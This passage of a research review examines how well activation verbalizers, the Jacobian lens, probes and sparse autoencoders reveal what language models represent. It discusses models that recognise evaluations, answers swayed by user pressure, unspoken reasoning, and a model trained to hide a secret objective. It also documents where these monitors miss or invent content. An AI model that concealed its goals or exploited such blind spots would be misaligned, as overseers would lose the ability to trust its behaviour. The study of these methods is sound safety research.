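so only about one description in eight is entirely correct. The average description has 18 true claims and two false ones, and nothing in the text marks the false ones. For all 20 claims to be true nine times out of ten, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

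Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a verbalizer that gets the topic wrong will get several details wrong at once. Entirely correct descriptions would then be more common than 12%, but descriptions would still average two errors each.

Auditors also look for surprising claims, such as a hint of a hidden motive, rather than picking claims at random. If a verbalizer mistakenly mentions a hidden motive in one description out of 200, someone who reads the descriptions for a thousand tokens will find about five such mentions, even if the model has no hidden motive.

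### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's own reconstructor could be used to find false claims, since a claim that doesn't reflect the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, the error rose more after deleting a true claim than a false one, and more after deleting a false but related claim than an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to show reliably whether any particular claim was true.

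*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that these results reflect closeness rather than truth. A false claim about the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor by moving the reconstruction towards the right region. If the error measured truth, a near miss would raise it as much as a wild invention. This distinction may not matter much for claims about the input text, because the true ones also tend to be the closest. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only these claims, and there is no evidence that the same holds for claims about what the model is doing.

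The paper's main argument is that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether the description is true. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

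An intervention can tell these explanations apart. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an analysis of its features suggested that it first represented Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had represented something else, such as large southern cities, the swap would probably have had a different effect.

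Words about a model's goals can affect the reconstruction, as they did when an edit from "reward" to "penalty" led Opus 4.6 to give more odd numbers. *Identify Without Explaining* accepts this, but points out that the evidence came from steering the model and observing its answers, not from the reconstruction score. Even the steering doesn't show whether the activation held a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or simply a tendency towards certain answers, since the edit could affect each in the same way.

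Denamganaï's proof that reconstruction scores can't guarantee accurate reading relies on a simple swap. Take any NLA and a rule σ that turns every possible description into a different one, without ever turning two descriptions into the same text. The rule might swap "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Apply it to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads. If AV stands for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the new pair turns an activation h into

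AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

where σ⁻¹ is the rule that undoes the swap. The two swaps cancel, so the reconstruction is the same vector as before, and every score that compares it with h is the same too. But a person who reads the text now believes that a conversation about trademarks was about copyright. The rule could equally well replace each description with a random text, as long as it did so consistently, and the reconstruction would still be unaffected.

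The proof shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate reading, but it doesn't show that training produces NLAs that reconstruct well and read inaccurately. The warm start and the penalty for drifting from it both favour ordinary English, and Denamganaï acknowledges that good reconstruction and accurate reading may go together in the NLAs that people actually train.

However, there is evidence that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions are implausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers gave an NLA implausible descriptions in the warm start. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal start. A judge found 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's. The low figure for the normal NLA is also worrying, although it comes from a small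 model and is well below what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Opus 4.6.

A description that gets nearly every detail wrong may still allow a decent reconstruction if it conveys, for example, the rough topic or the last word of the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim in a description at a time, for instance to a contrary claim, and checking whether the reconstruction depends on it. The audit detected dependence for only about 2% of the prominent specific claims, even though the whole descriptions reconstructed the activations well above chance, so the reconstructor was apparently relying on the gist.

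The paper also reports on pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors trained in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions are known. These pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. The paraphrasing and translation tests on the Claude NLAs would miss codes of this kind.

### Describing the pressure but not its effect

Besides making false claims, a description can leave out what an auditor wants to know. For example, when a chatbot agrees with a user's opinion, the reply alone doesn't show whether it would have given the same answer anyway or changed its answer to match the user's. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether descriptions from two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, can show which happened.

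Sood asked each model opinion questions twice, once plainly and once with pressure towards a particular answer. The pressure might be a user's stated opinion, a claim that most people in a survey chose option C, or four example questions that all had the same answer letter. A model counted as swayed if it switched to the favoured answer. Sood then took an activation from the end of the pressured prompt, had the NLA describe it, and trained a simple classifier on the words in the descriptions.

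On international survey questions, the classifier identified the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It also usually identified the direction of the pressure, with an AUROC of 0.81 or 0.92 where there were enough cases to measure it. But its AUROC for whether the pressure had changed the answer was only about 0.6, and predictions from the model's answer alone did just as well. With the supposed survey, for example, the AUROC was 0.577 using the descriptions and 0.579 using only the answer.

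The activations did contain the information, since a linear probe reached 0.859 in the same survey test, although its advantage was much smaller for other kinds of pressure. The descriptions did much better on a different set of questions, scoring between 0.83 and 0.92. However, that set contained only 32 distinct claims, and stated opinions swayed the models in 47% of trials, so the classifier may have had an easier task. Denamganaï's hint experiment supports the survey result, because a probe there also found an influence that the descriptions omitted.

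To find out why the descriptions omit the influence of the user's opinion, Sood added a sentence to each one stating whether the opinion had influenced the model. The true version didn't improve the reconstruction more than the false version, and both led to worse reconstructions than an unrelated sentence of similar length. Sood concludes that training never rewarded the verbalizer for mentioning the influence.

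That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The reconstructor was trained on descriptions of texts, which probably included few sentences about whether a model had changed its mind, so it may not have been able to use one. A reconstructor trained on some such sentences might use them. Sood proposes adding a reward for reporting the influence, which would test the explanation more directly.

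Sood also tested whether a language model can be trusted to judge descriptions, as many of these studies assume. The judge saw 40 pairs of descriptions and had to choose the one from the swayed model. Sood planted a word in every description of a swayed model and in none of the others, so a judge that noticed it could have got every pair right. The judge chose correctly 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. A judge can therefore miss a pattern that a simple word count would find, so its failure to see any difference is weak evidence that there is none. The result doesn't show that such judges can't understand descriptions, because a careful human reader might also ignore a word that has nothing to do with the question.

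### Choosing the true account from a lineup

For practical oversight, a description has to help a reader reject false accounts of what happened, but it can get some details wrong. Denamganaï measured this with something like a police lineup, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and nearly 100 real chatbot conversations.

For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions, changing one or two claims in each. For instance, a false version might replace a reality-shifting adventure with a time-travelling one. Another model read the NLA's description of an activation from the end of the conversation and picked the account that best matched the description.

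The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. But a lineup can give away its answer if the edited accounts all read a little oddly. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the description of a different conversation, which can't help except by accident, and used the result as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right description covers:

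gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. Comparing 0.615 with 0.5 instead of the floor would make the descriptions seem about twice as helpful.

In an easier lineup, the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to match the description to the right conversation. Qwen's gains here ranged from 58% to 74%, depending on the method of reading. The descriptions evidently contain enough to identify a conversation, but little that distinguishes a true account of it from a similar but false one.

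| What the accounts differ in | Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | NLA for Qwen | 58–74% |
| One or two claims | NLA for Qwen, read by a judge | 12% |
| One or two claims | NLA for Gemma, read by a judge | about 25% |
| One or two claims | Activation oracle for Gemma, read by a judge | 19% |
| One or two claims | Logit lens, read by a judge | at most 7% |
| One or two claims | The conversation itself, read by a judge | 92–100% |

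Other methods led to much the same conclusion. When the NLA's reconstructor picked the account, as in the test for a private code, the gains were about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma, but they were no longer significant after the true account was paraphrased. The reconstructor had apparently responded to the true account's original wording, which a person reading for meaning would not need.

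The comparison with the conversation itself is weaker evidence against NLAs than it looks. The activation is computed from the conversation, and the description from the activation, so neither can contain more information about the conversation than the conversation itself. An NLA is unnecessary for finding out what a user asked. The lineup also requires details from anywhere in the conversation, while the NLA describes the activation at a single token near the end in a few sentences. A linear probe trained to summarise the conversation from the same activation gained only 17%, so many of the details may have been hard to recover from that token by any method.

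The activation oracle was at a disadvantage too. It received only the request "Describe this text", which was not one of its training questions, and the activation came from a layer it had not been trained on. An oracle that could see the candidate accounts and answer questions about them might do much better.

Still, the lineup uses facts that anyone can check. If an NLA can't tell a true account from a close rival here, there is little reason to trust it on questions about the model's intentions, where the competing accounts may also differ in only one claim.

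### Reading for themes and checking the rest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes instead of relying on individual claims, and to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. Their error rates support this advice, as does the large difference between identifying a conversation and getting its details right. But a theme is often too broad to settle a safety question. In the case of the ignored tool result, deception would be a theme whether the model planned to deceive the user or recognized the discrepancy late.

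They also recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. A false description then wastes some time but doesn't become a false conclusion, and this approach worked well for the replies in Russian. *Identify Without Explaining* agrees with the advice but objects that it works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a claim about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data, but they know the truth about strategic deception or hidden goals only in models they have built to have them. Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, presents NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself".

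The best-developed attempt to check a claim whose truth nobody can observe concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies, and flagged the transcript if any description treated the situation as a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in each of 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering away from it lowered the rate, as expected.

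These are good reasons to think the descriptions respond to something real, but *Identify Without Explaining* argues that they don't establish what it is. A model might represent only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, and the descriptions would change in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn against treating the rate as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In one evaluation, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own text did, apparently because the sampled tokens mostly missed the passage where the model discussed it.

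They do give reasons to prefer an NLA to asking the model afterwards. A model that rereads a whole conversation can put together clues it had not connected at the time, whereas a verbalizer can draw inferences from only one activation. The verbalizer is also less likely to share the target's reasons for lying. Both points seem right, but the verbalizer can still add its own knowledge, as the example of the people in the made-up world showed.

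*Identify Without Explaining* proposes three changes to how researchers report descriptions. First, researchers would separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and mark the latter as hypotheses until an experiment supports them. Second, they would test a sample of these hypotheses by intervention. Third, they would publish the rate of false claims about the input text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims nobody can check. It is reasonable to expect claims about a model's goals to be no more reliable than claims about its input, although nobody has shown this.

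The proposed test would apply the method of the rabbit and mouse experiment to single claims. For example, a researcher might change "the model wants to reassure the user" to "the model wants to warn the user". If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, steering can show whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the edit implies. The test could be automated, but a failure would be ambiguous because even the rhyme edit often failed.

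*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that two natural training fixes fail. Training to bring the model's internal state and its reconstruction closer together removed content that a probe could previously read, presumably because a simpler state is easier to reconstruct. Using a fixed probe to check that the content was still there also failed, because the model's representations drifted until the probe no longer fitted them. The paper instead proposes supervising the model under investigation so that its activations remain decodable and explanations of them can be verified. Only someone who can retrain the model could use this approach. A developer would need to adopt it before deployment, because an auditor who applied it afterwards would be examining a different model from the one they wanted to explain.

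## How much of what a network represents can be put into words?

Better training may reduce a verbalizer's mistakes, but some descriptions fall short for other reasons. A network may have a concept that people have no word for, because nobody has needed to single out the things it groups together.

Sometimes a suitable word exists but the verbalizer doesn't produce it. Bersia and Gaintseva found such a blind spot for words that a probe could still detect. The oracles often failed even when a judge also accepted close associates of the word. In the clearest case, oracles trained on models with the same secret succeeded 51% of the time by this looser standard, compared with 99% for an oracle trained on the original model.

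An explanation may also need to describe a structure that no single activation shows. Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven points on a circle and adds days by moving around it. A verbalizer could correctly describe one activation as "Tuesday" and another as "Friday", but someone reading both descriptions would learn nothing about the circle. Inventing a word or training the verbalizer to use more of the words it knows wouldn't help.

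### Finding what a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the directions in an activation that make a model more likely to say a particular token, either immediately or later in the text. Their method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of a final-layer activation for a tiny change in each coordinate of an earlier one. The researchers calculate

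J = average of ∂h′/∂h

where h is an activation at the layer of interest and h′ is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W:

scores = W norm(Jh)

Without J, this is the logit lens.

Averaging distinguishes directions that generally raise a word's score from those that raise it in only one context. Suppose that adding one unit of direction A raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three contexts, while adding one unit of direction B changes it by 6, −4 and −2. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates A with "spider" but not B, even though B raises the score more than A does in the first context.

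In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens listed "spider" at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. The tuned lens is less useful for finding intermediate steps like this because it is trained to match the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer too early.

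The J-lens still produces only a ranked list of single tokens. Like the logit lens, it can't show how the tokens relate, and it may miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. For instance, many models split numbers into digits, so a model could have a direction for twenty-two but no token for it. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases.

### A small part of the activation

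Because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, the lens directions could in principle add up to any activation. But typically only about 25 are noticeably active at once in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from so few directions with positive weights. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

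The 25 tokens also overlap in meaning. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that later analyses found about six coherent ideas in total, usually one or two per layer.

Words may capture more than a tenth of what a network represents, because variance measures only how much activations differ. A yes-or-no signal could decide the model's answer while barely changing the activation. To test whether small components can matter this much, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, with about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders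 did so in only 5%, even after rescaling to the same size.

That result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output. The results for unspoken steps are more surprising. In questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the original concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, so most of the remainder's effect apparently passed through the J-space too.

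The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a range of layers, sparing the tokens the model was most likely to write next. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of this damage may have come from removing words the model was going to write a few tokens later, since the researchers spared only candidates for the next token. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results.

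A model can also use information without going through the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet processed a question about a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

In another test, Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the line length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When asked for the length of a line in the same text, Sonnet answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. So information that is missing from the lens can still be put into words. The current task may just not require the model to report it or reason with it. This matters for safety because, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes, the researchers concede that well-practised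 bad behaviour might bypass the J-space entirely.

### Does the lens work on other models?

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports being convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. Nanda's team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. The model may not be working in two steps there. For example, "France" and "Paris" might both depend on a general direction for French things.

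Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Even a correct token can need interpretation. In Qwen, for example, the team found preliminary evidence that Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" become active on ambiguous sentences and affect how the model processes them.

The J-lens did much worse in a test on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger. It was also better at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, a task that should have favoured the J-lens. Fitting the J-lens to 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. These results are good evidence against preferring the J-lens on every model, but they don't test whether it finds unspoken intermediate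 concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

*Small models have a global workspace* applies the J-lens to five models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including the same two versions of GPT-2. In some of them, editing the content the lens revealed could change the final answer, but none of the five could report that content when asked. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 models and warns that swaps in small models easily go too far unless the user limits them to fewer layers. A failed swap in a small model may therefore be due to the settings.

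### Can a verbalizer describe the rest?

An NLA isn't limited to single tokens, so it might describe more of an activation than the J-lens can. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* measures reconstruction inside and outside the J-space separately for an NLA trained on Qwen 3.6-27B. Reconstruction inside the J-space was already near its best when training began, while reconstruction outside it almost tripled during training and accounted for about 95% of the total improvement.

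The text evidently helps to reconstruct much that the lens doesn't list, but its claims may still be false. A reward designed to reduce false claims changed the wording of the descriptions but hardly affected the division between inside and outside.

*Models are blind outside the J-space* argues that NLAs can read information that the models themselves can't report. In its tests, an NLA named all 24 concepts that the researcher injected. It still described France when the prompt gave the vector's meaning as "ocean". When the researcher injected a concept weakly into neutral text, the NLA named it 46% of the time, and it never named the concept without an injection. These tests are convincing evidence that the NLA responds to the vector. But a full concept vector includes its J-space part, so the tests alone don't show that the NLA can describe the rest.

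### Do unspoken steps appear in descriptions?

For safety, the most useful descriptions would reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. *WorkspaceBench*, by Blank, Bhatia, Ong and Nanda (2026), tests how well several methods reveal intermediate results in Qwen3.6-27B. As Denamganaï describes it, one question asks for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. The answer is "Fe", so the method should reveal "iron". The benchmark includes a question only if the model answers it correctly more than 80% of the time without writing out its reasoning, and if neither the prompt nor the continuation names the intermediate result.

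NLAs revealed much of this content. A language model given only the prompt also did well, unsurprisingly, because the researchers had chosen many of the questions by working out the intermediate result from the prompt themselves. An NLA could therefore recover "atomic number 26" and supply "iron" from its own knowledge of chemistry. The logit lens became much more competitive when the researchers collected its tokens from many layers and had a language model summarise them as concepts.

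Nearly every NLA description contained at least one claim that the surrounding text directly contradicted. This measure penalizes long descriptions, because a description with one error counts the same as one with ten. Still, Blank and colleagues conclude that if most of the checkable claims are false, the rest deserve little confidence.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* uses harder questions. It gave three open models about 900 competition maths problems and required an immediate answer, so any reasoning had to happen in a single pass through the network. An NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer. Another language model graded whether the description revealed the tested model's answer, its method, its intermediate values and any mistake.

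The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was close to useless. The table shows results for the other two models on the 123 easiest problems. Each model got 45 right and 78 wrong.

| What the description contains | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, anywhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
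| Hints of steps that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions were most informative when the model was right, but an auditor would usually care more about the reasoning behind a wrong answer. The pattern also fits confabulation, since it is easier to invent a plausible route to a correct answer than to a wrong one. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problem alone. A single made-up description usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten led to one that was just as good.

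An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer signs of confabulation. Given activations from the text of the problem, it wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer, and it did so about as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong.

In another test, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup in one problem, which changes how many cans a dollar buys. For all three NLAs, the average activation over the different prices was closer to the real activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. The fraction of variance explained on these variants would therefore be below zero. Gemma's NLA responded to the price, but its errors were larger than the differences it needed to describe.

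One description seemed to explain a mistake by Gemma. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number, which matched its wrong answer. Steering Gemma with an edited version of the description produced the correct answer. But a steering vector from another problem also worked 17% of the time, and Claude Opus guessed the mistake without the description.

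These results don't prove that the NLAs missed any reasoning. The models may have guessed many of the answers, and they may not yet have reached an answer by the layer that the NLAs read, about two thirds of the way through the model. Single-pass reasoning in more capable models could be easier to detect.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that even an accurate verbalizer would have difficulty describing a network if human language lacked the right concepts. Human words reflect human needs, and a model may categorize the world differently. They propose creating new words that are general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

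To train such a word, researchers add a token to a model's vocabulary and adjust only that token's vector until prompts containing the new word produce the desired behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of a reply and another that makes replies more varied. These experiments show that a model can learn a new word. But length and variety are ordinary human concepts, so the experiments provide little evidence that models have important concepts that English can't express.

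A new word also doesn't help people until they learn what it means. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), models described their new words in English. The researchers tested each description by using it in a prompt in place of the word. Some descriptions contained words that affected the model much as the new word did, although people would see no connection in meaning, so a description can work for the model and still mislead a human reader.

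Animal brains offer another way to test whether existing words are enough. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area of the macaque brain, and 205 in V4, a later one. They used digital twins, networks trained on recordings to predict the neurons' responses. For each neuron, the twin picked from 1.2 million images the 15 predicted to activate it most and the 15 predicted to activate it least. A language model captioned these images and summarised what each set had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the summaries, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

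Pictures made from descriptions of what activates a neuron drove 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Pictures made from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron brought 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile. In V1, descriptions of what activates a neuron worked about as well, but descriptions of what suppresses it worked for only 56% of neurons.

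The V4 results suggest that a concept can be described even if it has no name. Many of the descriptions combine shape, colour and texture, so a phrase can describe something that no single word does. But monkeys and people see similar things with similar visual systems, so human words may describe a monkey's neurons better than a language model's internal features. Language models do learn from human writing, though, which may bring many of their concepts closer to ours.

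The test is also easier to pass in some ways. The twin predicted the responses to the new pictures, and nobody showed these pictures to a monkey. The researchers adjusted each picture to the neuron's preferred position, scale and orientation, so the words didn't have to specify them. A description that is too narrow, like "golden retriever puppies" for the golden retriever neuron, can also pass.

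Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be badly suited to describing the fine visual patterns that suppress V1 neurons. A few numbers can be a better explanation than a paragraph. For example, neuroscientists have long described the patterns that activate V1 neurons with Gabor functions, which specify the orientation and spacing of light and dark stripes.

### When one activation isn't enough

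Words can often describe an algorithm adequately once someone has found it. "The model adds days by moving around a circle" is ordinary English, but a description of one activation would not be enough evidence for it. A researcher would have to compare the activations for all seven days and then test whether moving a point around the circle changes the model's answer accordingly.

Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables a model stores and finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the J-lens does the first. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Comparing the layers reveals the order of the steps, but not how the model adds 4 and 17.

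Asking the model doesn't solve this problem either. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. A verbalizer could make the same mistake by describing the method taught in schools.

Reading one activation can also miss where the model uses a piece of information. Denamganaï notes that attention can carry content from earlier tokens to later behaviour, bypassing the activation that an NLA describes. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that, in questions about cities, the state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name changed the answer more often. Equally accurate descriptions of the two activations would not reveal this difference.

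## Which approach does better on the same task?

The fairest way to compare the two approaches is to have a probe and a verbalizer read the same activation, then use their outputs to answer the same question. Denamganaï's experiment with hints comes close. The question is whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, which nobody can tell by reading the conversation.

### Detecting a feature chosen in advance

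Denamganaï had Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Each model saw every question without a hint and then with four kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or code that supposedly grades the answer. If the model chooses B without a hint but switches to D when the professor recommends D, the hint caused the answer. In the control version, the professor recommends B, which the model would have chosen anyway. Both conversations contain a hint and an answer that agrees with it, so distinguishing them requires knowing the model's answer without a hint.

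A linear probe on the activation just before the answer reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The NLAs produced 465 descriptions at the same position for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, and none mentioned a hint. When Denamganaï used these descriptions to choose between a true and a false account, as in the lineup experiment, the gain was at most 8%, compared with at most 5% for the logit lens and an activation oracle.

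The probe could have scored well just by detecting whether the hinted option was correct. Hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, whereas control hints pointed to the model's own choice, which was usually right. Knowing the correct answers was therefore enough to reach an AUROC of 0.82 on one set of questions, without any information about the model. Denamganaï also tested the probe on questions from that set that Qwen gets wrong anyway, where this shortcut doesn't work. The probe scored 0.84 on these, though with a wide margin of error.

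The comparison still favours the probe in two ways. Denamganaï trained it on labelled examples of this question, while the verbalizer was given no question. Denamganaï also compared nine positions and used the one where the probe worked best, so descriptions of other tokens might mention the hint. But an auditor relying on the descriptions at this position would have missed an influence that a simple classifier could detect.

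In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev compared probes with a verbalizer trained on the round trip from activation to text and back. The verbalizer described activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens. GPT-5 then used each description to answer a yes-or-no question about the original text. The table shows both methods' accuracy when they used the last token's activation.

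| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| What language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions did almost as well on topic and tense, but could not identify the language at all. Chalnev had trained the verbalizer only on English. Adding other languages to training raised accuracy on language identification to 78.5%.

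Descriptions can do badly on such questions even when they contain no false claims. For example, if they mention the person's gender in 40% of cases and are always right when they do, and GPT-5 guesses in the other 60%, GPT-5's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The probe doesn't have this problem because its only output is the answer to the question.

Omission is only part of the explanation. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B short calculations such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe identified the first digit every time. The descriptions contained that digit in about half the cases and never gave the full answer. The verbalizer mostly wrote common numbers such as 5, 10 and 12, whatever the calculation. Chalnev concludes that anyone who knows the question in advance should train a probe.

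Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles on a set of narrow tasks. The oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly outperformed them. This suggests that a language model can learn to read the relevant features from an activation. However, an oracle trained this way needs the same labelled examples as a probe and takes far more compute to run. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned its line of reasoning.

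### Sparse autoencoders and known concepts

SAEs have also done worse than probes at detecting known features. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises two large evaluations from the same year. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

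Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't be the full explanation, because a probe trained on few examples may not find all the information in an activation, and SAE features could make the relevant part easier to find. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on SAE features outperformed probes on activations when the SAE probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Using the highest strength may help with concepts that appear at only one or two tokens.

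Peng and colleagues mainly argue that these evaluations test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Detection and steering require the researcher to specify a concept before starting, whereas the goal of discovery is to find one. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline. An SAE lists thousands of features of the headlines, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks. If one of those is labelled "surprise", the researcher can hypothesize that surprise makes people click. A probe could test that hypothesis, but someone would have to think of surprise first.

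An "unknown" concept here is one that the researcher didn't know was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar, as surprise is. The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains most of the results, and it applies equally well to verbalizers. But there is less positive evidence than negative. Peng and colleagues describe two successful uses in detail, and one of them comes from Movva's own research.

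### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs and SAEs on a discovery task, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Its training began with documents about an invented Oxford paper. According to this paper, reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, overrate 52 kinds of reply, such as recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these supposed biases and to hide this.

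An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Noticing that the model puts chocolate in recipes was not enough. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the invented paper.

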